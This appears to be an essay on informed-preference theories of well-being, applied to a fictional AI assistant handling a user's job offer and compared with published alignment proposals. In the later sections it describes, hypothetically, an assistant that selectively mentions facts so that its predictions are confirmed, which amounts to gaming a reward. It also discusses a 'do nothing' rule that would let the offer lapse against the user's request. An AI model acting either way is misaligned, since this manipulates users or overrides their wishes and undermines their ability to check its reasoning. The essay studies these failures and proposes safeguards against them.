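- Some advice rests on an experience that nobody can check. The adviser may insist that eating a mango produces exactly the delight that the person once got from ice cream, but nobody else can compare the two feelings.
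- Some advice rests on desires that may change again. Even a fully informed person learns something by living another day, so what she wants for herself today may not be what she wants tomorrow.

The remaining advice is based on the person's settled goals, or goals they have good reason to adopt, and on information that others can verify. This is close to the strict rule about means, except that it allows some changes in the person's goals when there is good reason for them.

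Shemmer thinks that this is the only coherent version of Railton's theory, and that it gives the wrong answer in some cases. In one case, Shemmer wants to see the new Bond film. It is a good action film, but he has a terrible time and wishes he had seen a drama. His informed self knew this would happen, but could not have justified advising him to see a drama instead, because nothing about the film showed that he would hate it. In another case, a man who despises gay people has an informed self who came to respect them while stranded on an island for two weeks with a gay companion. The informed self thinks that prejudice is holding the actual man back, but the actual man would conclude that his informed self had gone mad.

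The first case is less of a problem for an assistant than for a theory of well-being. Shemmer can't appeal to the pleasure of a good evening, because he thinks the theory has to explain what pleasure is. An assistant can assume that the man wants to enjoy himself. If most people with his tastes had left the cinema early, that would be checkable evidence for choosing something else. The second case is harder, because the man distrusts everyone who could tell him that he is wrong. Under this rule, the more unreasonably someone distrusts others, the harder it may seem to justify advice to them. The word "good" in "good reason to trust" is supposed to prevent this, but someone then has to judge whose testimony the man ought to believe.

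### Facts a person could be expected to find

Another way to limit the facts is to include only those the person could reasonably have found. Tyndal, in *Moderate Idealization and Information Acquisition Responsibilities*, distinguishes full idealization, which imagines someone with perfect information and flawless reasoning, from moderate idealization, which assumes less. He starts from the philosopher Gerald Gaus's view that a person has a sufficient reason if a "respectable amount" of good reasoning would lead them to it without uncovering an equally accessible reason against it.

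Tyndal argues that this measure doesn't work for information, because it matters which facts a person considers, not how many. Someone who spends six hours reading Wikipedia takes in plenty of information but still has no excuse for ignoring an important message on their phone. He also thinks that "accessible" is too weak a requirement, because anyone with an internet connection has access to far more than they could read.

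On his account, a person is responsible for learning a fact only if they are aware of the decision it bears on and at least one of these conditions holds:

1. Their society or profession expects its members to know such things, and the fact would reveal a reason that is crucial to the decision.
2. They have learned from a reliable source how to find the fact.
3. They have made a commitment that includes finding it.
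4. The decision is exceptionally important, and they have time for a thorough investigation.

Tyndal illustrates the first two conditions with Susan, who is choosing between two houses. If she buys one with mould without having it inspected, she had a reason not to buy it, because American buyers are expected to get an inspection. If she hires an inspector but the house turns out to have a water pipe corroded by chemicals that a nearby laundry spilled years ago, she has done nothing wrong, because ordinary buyers don't order the environmental report that would have mentioned the spill. If the inspector had advised her to get the report, she would have been responsible for what it contained.

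This seems a sensible account of when we can hold people to a reason they have overlooked. Tyndal worries about people who demand that others act on information they had no duty to acquire. But an informed preference isn't a demand or an accusation. Fred may have had no duty, and perhaps no way, to find out which box contained the diamond, but his helper should still give him box B. Helpers are often most useful when they know something the person could not have been expected to find out.

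The conditions work better when applied to the assistant's own research. The assistant should look into the debts before accepting if careers advisers normally check an employer's accounts, if a reliable source has warned it about the firm, or if Dana has asked it to watch for financial trouble. It should also look if the decision is important enough and there is time. The assistant can use these conditions to decide when it has searched enough, but a fact it has already found can belong in the estimate even if it had no duty to look for it.

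### Ready agreement and warnings from a distance

Yudkowsky proposes a stricter limit for people who help one another. A human helper should extrapolate only a short distance, stopping where the other person would no longer readily agree with the predicted wish. Fred would readily agree to take box B once he heard where the diamond was, but not to abandon his whole view of life because a helper had predicted where ten years of philosophy would lead him.

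This rule is very useful because a helper can often check the prediction by giving the explanation and seeing whether the person agrees. However, people sometimes agree too readily or not readily enough. Dana might immediately reject an accurate account of her rivalry with her sister because it hurt her pride, or accept a poor argument because it flattered her. The assistant could require that she agree for a good reason, as Shemmer does, but it would then have to judge her reasons instead of relying on her answer alone. Ready agreement is best treated as a necessary condition for acting without asking Dana, not as proof that the prediction is right.

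Yudkowsky allowed more distant predictions to count for a powerful AI acting on behalf of humanity, though more readily as warnings than as directions. If a much better-informed Dana would be horrified by the move, the assistant might hold back the acceptance and tell her why. But it shouldn't start selling her flat just because that better-informed Dana would want her to sell it and join a monastery.

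The harm from each kind of mistake can justify this asymmetry. Suppose that a warranted pause saves Dana from a loss of 9, while a needless pause causes a loss of 1 through delay. If p is the chance that the warning is right, pausing is worth 9p - (1 - p), which is positive if p is greater than one tenth. But if the offer expires tonight, pausing means losing the job, and a needless pause causes a loss of 9. Pausing is then worth 9p - 9(1 - p), so p has to be greater than one half. The lower standard of evidence for warnings is therefore justified only if Dana can still ignore the warning after pausing.

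It can also be unclear which choice counts as holding back. Dana asked the assistant to accept the offer, so a distant self who wanted her to stay would be warning her. If she had asked it to decline, that same self would be supporting her request, and a distant self who wanted her to go would be warning her. The asymmetry therefore protects people more from actions they might regret than from opportunities they might regret missing. This is reasonable when the action is harder to undo than the missed opportunity, but Dana could come home after a year, and the employer might never repeat its offer.

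### Informed selves who disagree

All these rules assume a single informed Dana to consult. Some philosophers object that there are many, that they disagree, and that none has any authority over the actual Dana until she grants it. Suppose Dana cares about both her career and her parents but hasn't settled which comes first. One informed Dana puts her career first and goes, while another puts her parents first and stays. Both know everything about the job, and neither has made a mistake in reasoning.

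If facts don't determine what to want for its own sake, more facts can't settle which of the two sides is right. The assistant could look for a procedure that does, such as a year of reflection or a debate between them, but it would then have to justify the procedure. Dana's present opinion about how to reflect may also be confused, and the assistant can't ask an idealized Dana until it knows how to idealize her. Her approval afterwards would do little to justify the procedure, as with Brandt's.

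The objection doesn't affect the simplest cases. Any informed version of Fred would want box B, and few informed versions of Dana would move abroad to join a firm that had already closed. When nearly all the plausible versions of a person agree, the assistant doesn't need to choose among them. But the objection does undermine the idea that the assistant would reach a single true verdict if it kept adding facts.

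Philosophers have considered two ways to settle such disagreements. One is for the informed selves to vote. Suppose that the assistant models a hundred informed Danas, who can choose going for good, going for a year's trial, or staying:

| Number of informed Danas | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Go for good | Trial | Stay |
| 35 | Stay | Trial | Go for good |
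| 25 | Trial | Stay | Go for good |

If only first choices count, going for good wins with 40 votes. If a first choice earns two points and a second choice one, the trial wins with 125 points, staying gets 95, and going for good comes last with 80. The second method seems better here, since 60 of the 100 Danas would prefer either alternative to going for good. But the assistant also has to decide how many Danas of each kind to model, and no fact about the job determines that.

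Another objection is that the actual Dana might have no reason to care about the result. The selves who support the trial could have incompatible reasons, and we could hardly expect her to work out the count herself. People who base a person's good on her desires usually hope that the answer will move her, but this one might not.

The other solution is to let the actual Dana choose which informed self to trust. That self then acts like a trustee, using her own judgement on Dana's behalf instead of following instructions. The actual Dana can make this choice even though she is the least informed, because all the candidates are well informed and consistent, so she can't choose one who has misunderstood the job. She doesn't have to choose the one most like herself. She might see a bolder version of herself and realize she has always wanted to be that person.

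This seems the better solution, and Dana's assistant could use a simple form of it by describing a career-minded and a family-minded Dana and asking which she would rather be guided by. But the proposal concerns the self she *would* choose if she knew about all of them. If she is on her flight and the assistant has to predict her choice, the familiar problem returns, because the answer she would give may depend on which self the assistant described first and how attractively.

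### What each rule admits

The table shows how each rule would treat Dana's six facts. The first column of rules is based on Sobel's reason for adding information, and the fourth on Tyndal's conditions as they apply to Dana herself.

| Fact | Accurate picture of the option | Railton's adviser | Advice that someone could justify | Facts she could be expected to find | Ready agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
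| The firm may go bankrupt | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if she had time to check | Yes |
| What daily life would be like | Yes, including how it would feel | Yes | Only what others can verify and what bears on her goals | What residents could tell her | As far as she can grasp a description |
| Living there changes people's values | The prediction, but not the new values | Yes, but the rule does not settle whose values decide | The prediction, and new values she has good reason to adopt | The prediction, if she had time to look into it | The prediction, and changes she would welcome |
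| Her wish grew out of rivalry | Only its effects on life there | Yes | Only if it bears on her goals | Only if it gives her a reason she should have noticed | Not if she would deny it |
| The genetic result | Yes, if it affects her life there | Yes | Yes, since a doctor could confirm it | Probably, given what is at stake | Probably, if she could bear to hear it |
| The argument about a good life | No | Yes | Only if it gives her good reason to change her goals | No, unless she had some duty to seek it out | Only if it is easy to explain and accept |

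The rules agree about the bankruptcy and disagree most about the rivalry and the argument. An assistant could take the cautious approach of acting on facts that pass every rule and raising the others with Dana, but it might still use a fact in a way she wouldn't welcome. If the genetic result affects her life abroad, it passes or probably passes every rule, because the rules all concern whether a fact is relevant, credible or easy to accept. None of them covers her request not to see the result, so the assistant has to treat that request as a separate limit on what it may use.

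## What AI alignment proposals let the informed principal know

Dana's assistant is fictional, but companies that sell real ones also have to decide how far an assistant should look beyond a user's words. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, have each published a document on how they want their models to behave. Researchers in AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act on what people want or value, have proposed more formal rules.

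### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists five things Claude should consider when someone gives it a task. "Immediate desires" are the outcomes the person is asking for, "final goals" are the objectives behind the request, and "background desiderata" are unstated standards that the work should meet. Claude should also respect the user's autonomy and give weight to their long-term wellbeing. Dana's immediate desire is for the assistant to send the acceptance. Her final goal may be a better career, and she presumably expects the assistant not to tell the employer about her sister.

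A final goal in this sense need not be something the person wants for its own sake. In one example, a user asks Claude to fix a bug because they want the whole program to work, which they probably want for some further reason. Claude should point out any other bugs it notices but not necessarily fix them. If Claude treated the firm's debts the same way, it would tell Dana about them but wouldn't decline the job for her.

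In such cases, Claude itself selects the facts from whatever it knows or comes across. Askell and colleagues warn it against making "too many of its own assumptions about what the user “really” wants", and tell it to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. But Dana's request isn't ambiguous, because she has plainly asked the assistant to accept. The doubt is whether she would still want to accept if she knew more.

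The constitution comes closest to describing an idealized self in a passage on dependence. Users may rely on Claude in ways they "would endorse on reflection", as when someone wants code without learning how to write it. That person could decide whether they endorse this in a few seconds, using what they already know. The passage doesn't specify whether the reflecting person learns anything new, how long they reflect, or whether their goals may change. For example, Dana might be happy tonight to let an assistant manage her career, but not after a year of thinking about what makes a life go well.

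Askell and colleagues do allow some changes in a person's ends, since they want Claude to support people's growth. They exclude manipulation and tell Claude to draw on humanity's accumulated wisdom about being a good presence in someone's life. This gives some guidance, but people disagree about what growth is. If Dana came to care less about promotion after two years abroad, her new friends might call the change growth, while her old manager might think it a waste.

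Other companies can also influence what the real Dana hears. The constitution counts Anthropic, users and "operators", the businesses that build products with Claude, as principals. An airline may tell Claude not to discuss the weather, and Claude should then tell customers who ask that it can't discuss it. A relocation company might forbid mentioning the winters in the new city. Claude should trust operators less when an instruction could do more harm, so it might refuse to keep quiet about the debts. But it could well follow the instruction about the winters, and Dana would learn that the topic was forbidden only if she raised it.

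### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. The company reorganized the document around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI describes this as "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them", as quoted in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Another value is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

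Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes one of the document's examples, which is close to Dana's case. A model helping someone compare job offers may use priorities they mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, but it must make these assumptions visible and let the person correct them. This protects well against outdated preferences. Dana may have wanted predictable hours two years ago because she had a sick dog, and if the assistant shows her the assumption, she can tell it that the dog has died.

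But the example is about what the person values, and doesn't settle which facts about the jobs to add. It is also an easy case, because the person has stated the priority herself. It would be much more awkward for an assistant to display the assumption that Dana wants to outdo her sister if it had inferred this from her messages. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, makes a similar complaint about the revision as a whole. He thinks several considerations already settle the answers to many of the new examples, so the examples don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

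Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as the documents describe, so the documents are evidence of what the companies intend, not of what an assistant would do with Dana's request.

### Preferences that the system can change

Both documents treat influence on the user as a matter for judgement. Carroll and colleagues gave the problem a mathematical form in 2024, and *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) describes and builds on it. Engineers often model a system that learns from rewards as a Markov decision process, in which the system's actions move the world between states and a fixed rule scores the results. Carroll and colleagues made the scoring rule part of the state, so an action can change both Dana's life and the way she judges it.

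Once her judgements can change, a designer has to decide which of them count. Carroll and colleagues showed that existing methods already make this decision implicitly:

| Method | Judgements it favours | What this would mean for Dana |
|---|---|---|
| Inferring goals from people's behaviour, or imitating it | Early ones, shown in what they have already done | Her past choices count, even if the move would change her |
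| Training on people's ratings of the system's answers | Later ones, made after the interaction | The answer she will rate highly counts, even if the conversation has changed her mind |
| Recommending whatever holds attention | Those of the moment | Another video about the city counts if she watches it |

Suppose again that the informed Dana values going abroad at 3 and staying at home at 5, but would value going at 9 once she had lived there. A system that favours early judgements would keep her at home, which could lock her into values she would have outgrown. A system that favours later judgements would send her abroad, but it also has an incentive to change her, because it can earn a better score by making her easier to please.

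Carroll and colleagues also considered a cautious rule, which allows an action only if it is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of values considered. Kanwal and Tran object that doing nothing always passes this test, so the rule would probably recommend it very often. The rule would forbid the assistant to accept the job, because Dana's present values favour staying. The assistant would then let the offer lapse, which is not neutral, since she has asked it to accept.

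This comparison covers whose values count and when, but not what Dana knows when she applies them. In the model, telling her a fact is an action like any other, so the system chooses which facts to tell her by the same standard it uses for its other actions.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) instead argues that an AI system should meet standards suited to its social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and that the people affected should agree on those standards. Under a standard for career advice, Dana's assistant might have to check the firm's accounts whether or not it expected her to care. Such a standard would settle what to look up and what to mention better than a prediction of her wishes could. But a standard that suits most people may leave out what matters most to Dana, which is also the weakness of judging a doctor's warnings by professional practice.

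### Richer models of value

A ranking of preferences doesn't record why someone holds them. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out that a person who puts career before relationships has the same ranking whether she is ambitious or giving in to pressure from others. They argue that adding a condition such as "full information" doesn't solve this, because deciding what counts as full requires an outside view about human flourishing. McQuillin and Sugden raised a similar objection.

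They are also dissatisfied with written principles, citing an earlier Model Spec as one example. They think such documents rely on a language model to interpret words like "wellbeing" without any account of what a value is or how one value supports another. The phrase "endorse on reflection" seems open to this criticism, because two models could follow it faithfully while attributing very different amounts of knowledge to the person.

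One proposal is to build "thick models of value", which would represent the reasons behind a preference as well as the preference itself. These models should distinguish what most people would recognize as values, such as love and responsibility, from tastes, fads and addictions. They should also distinguish a change of values that the person would endorse after reflection and deliberation from one caused by pressure or manipulation. In one example from the proposal, an assistant that receives a question about health works out that the user wants vitality and joy, not the longest possible life. The patient who confused health with thinness needed the same sort of clarification.

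These models would therefore permit some changes of ends, and the reasons they record would help select the facts. If Dana wants the job for the independence it offers, the assistant should look for facts about independence. Edelman and colleagues add that even choosing which questions to ask someone requires a theory of what values are. To find out whether Dana values integrity, for example, the assistant has to know that her choice between honesty and kindness would be evidence.

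Its proponents say the approach is still mostly theoretical. Its test of what counts as a value also has a drawback for an assistant that serves one person, because most people wouldn't recognize a wish to hold a saucer of mud as a value, yet Hubin seems right that the woman who has that wish needs no further reason. An assistant should be slower than a government to discount a wish just because it seems pointless.

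### Limits on how preferences may change

Kanwal and Tran accept that AI systems will inevitably influence what people want, and propose five constraints on how they do it. A system should avoid creating conflicts among a person's immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values. The person should endorse the result when she looks back on it. The system shouldn't change her preferences too much or too fast, or make her factual beliefs less accurate. When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

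The constraint on beliefs comes closest to specifying an information set. It applies to beliefs that influence what a person wants, and requires that the expected error in each of them not increase:

Expected error after the interaction ≤ error before it

A system may also reduce errors where it has reliable evidence. In earlier research, Kanwal and Tran found that students' preferences about education could rest on mistaken folk theories, and that correcting these theories changed the preferences. The constraint covers factual error but not moral disagreement, so it would let Dana's assistant correct her beliefs about the debts but not convert her to a new view of the good life.

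The limit on influence compares Dana's preferences with what they would have been under some baseline:

Gap at time t = distance between her average preferences with the system and her average preferences under the baseline

The gaps must add up to no more than a fixed budget, and no single gap may exceed a second limit. Suppose that without the assistant Dana would value going at 5 in each of the next three weeks, and that with it she values going at 6, 7 and 8 on average. The gaps are 1, 2 and 3, and their total of 6 exceeds a budget of 5.

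The formula has two weaknesses. Kanwal and Tran intend the second limit to control the speed of change, but it only caps the size of the gap, so the largest permitted gap could open in a single conversation. Averaging also cancels out influence in opposite directions. Suppose the assistant is equally likely to predict that Dana would go or stay, and then shifts her preference by 4 towards its prediction. The average shift is zero, so the formula leaves her preference unchanged even though the assistant moves it by 4 every time.

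Designers also have to choose the baseline, which might be an assistant that does very little or, in education, a human tutor. For Dana, a good careers adviser seems a fairer comparison than silence, because an adviser would change some people's goals too. Designers must also choose when she looks back. She might regret the move after a dark first winter and endorse it after two years, by which time her values have changed. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that their constraints embody moral choices, and that limits on influence may protect addictions and prejudices that a person would be better off without.

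### When the estimator also talks to the principal

An assistant that predicts what Dana would want and also talks to her can make its prediction come true without lying to her. A helper who never speaks to her can't do this, though his prediction can still be wrong.

Suppose going looks worth 5 to Dana and staying is worth 4, but she doesn't know two things. Rent in the new city is higher than she thinks, which would lower the value of going by 3. A former colleague she likes already works at the firm, which would raise it by 4.

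| What the assistant mentions | Value of going, as Dana sees it | Her choice |
|---|---|---|
| Neither fact | 5 | Go |
| The rent | 2 | Stay |
| The colleague | 9 | Go |
| Both facts | 6 | Go |

If the assistant has predicted that an informed Dana would decline, it might mention only the rent because that seems to be the fact that matters. She declines, and the prediction looks correct, although she would have gone if she had known both facts. The assistant doesn't need to intend this. If its developers reward it for predictions that people later confirm, it can learn to choose facts that get its predictions confirmed. Dana's answer, usually the best check on an estimate of what she wants, then becomes much weaker evidence.

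Kanwal and Tran's constraints could easily miss this. Mentioning the rent makes one belief more accurate and leaves the other unchanged, so no error increases. Their limit on influence measures preferences, but only her beliefs have changed. Whether she would later endorse the outcome depends on what she knows by then. She may be content at home if she never hears about the colleague, but annoyed if she does. The rule that she should endorse the result must therefore also specify an information set.

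The constraint on beliefs would catch the problem if it also covered Dana's overall picture of the job. She would value going at 6 if she knew both facts. She valued it at 5 before hearing about the rent and values it at 2 afterward, so her error grew from 1 to 4. But to measure this error, the assistant has to estimate the value she would reach with both facts, and it may have gotten that estimate wrong.

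Selecting what information people see can affect them even when no one is trying to persuade them. Kanwal and Tran cite an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users, in which changing the information people saw shifted the emotions they expressed. The experiment measured emotions across a population, so it doesn't show that an assistant could change anyone's decision about emigrating. An assistant that has read years of Dana's messages would know much more about which facts influence her, but the experiment doesn't show how much difference that would make.

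### Safeguards and their limits

OpenAI's requirement that a model show its assumptions would help Dana correct any that the assistant displayed. It wouldn't help her notice that the assistant had left out the colleague, because a list of assumptions doesn't include omissions. The assistant would also have to show her which facts it had considered and left out. That list could be very long and could reveal things she has asked not to know.

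According to Infobae, the Model Spec also lets users ask for a particular point of view, but the model shouldn't adopt one merely because it thinks they want to hear it. This rule should stop the assistant from selecting only cheerful facts for Dana because she sounds excited. It seems less useful when the assistant sincerely believes the rent is what matters.

Asking Dana more questions has limits too, because the wording of a question, like that of a description, can affect the answer. Kanwal and Tran mention the well-known finding that people favour a medical treatment more when they hear the chance of survival than when they hear the equivalent chance of death. The assistant could ask her the same question in two ways, though she may notice and try to be consistent.

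A better safeguard is for the assistant to decide what to tell Dana before it predicts what she would choose. It could select facts by the legal test of materiality, including those on both sides that she would probably find significant. The rent and the colleague would both pass this test. The order matters because an assistant that already has a prediction will tend to find the facts that support it more significant. The assistant must still judge what is significant to her, and if she reads only three lines, it will have to leave out some material facts.

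If the assistant has already made a prediction about Dana, it can show her the facts most likely to prove that prediction wrong. An assistant that expects her to decline should make sure she hears about the colleague. If she still declines, her answer is much better evidence that the prediction was right. The assistant can do this only with facts it has found.
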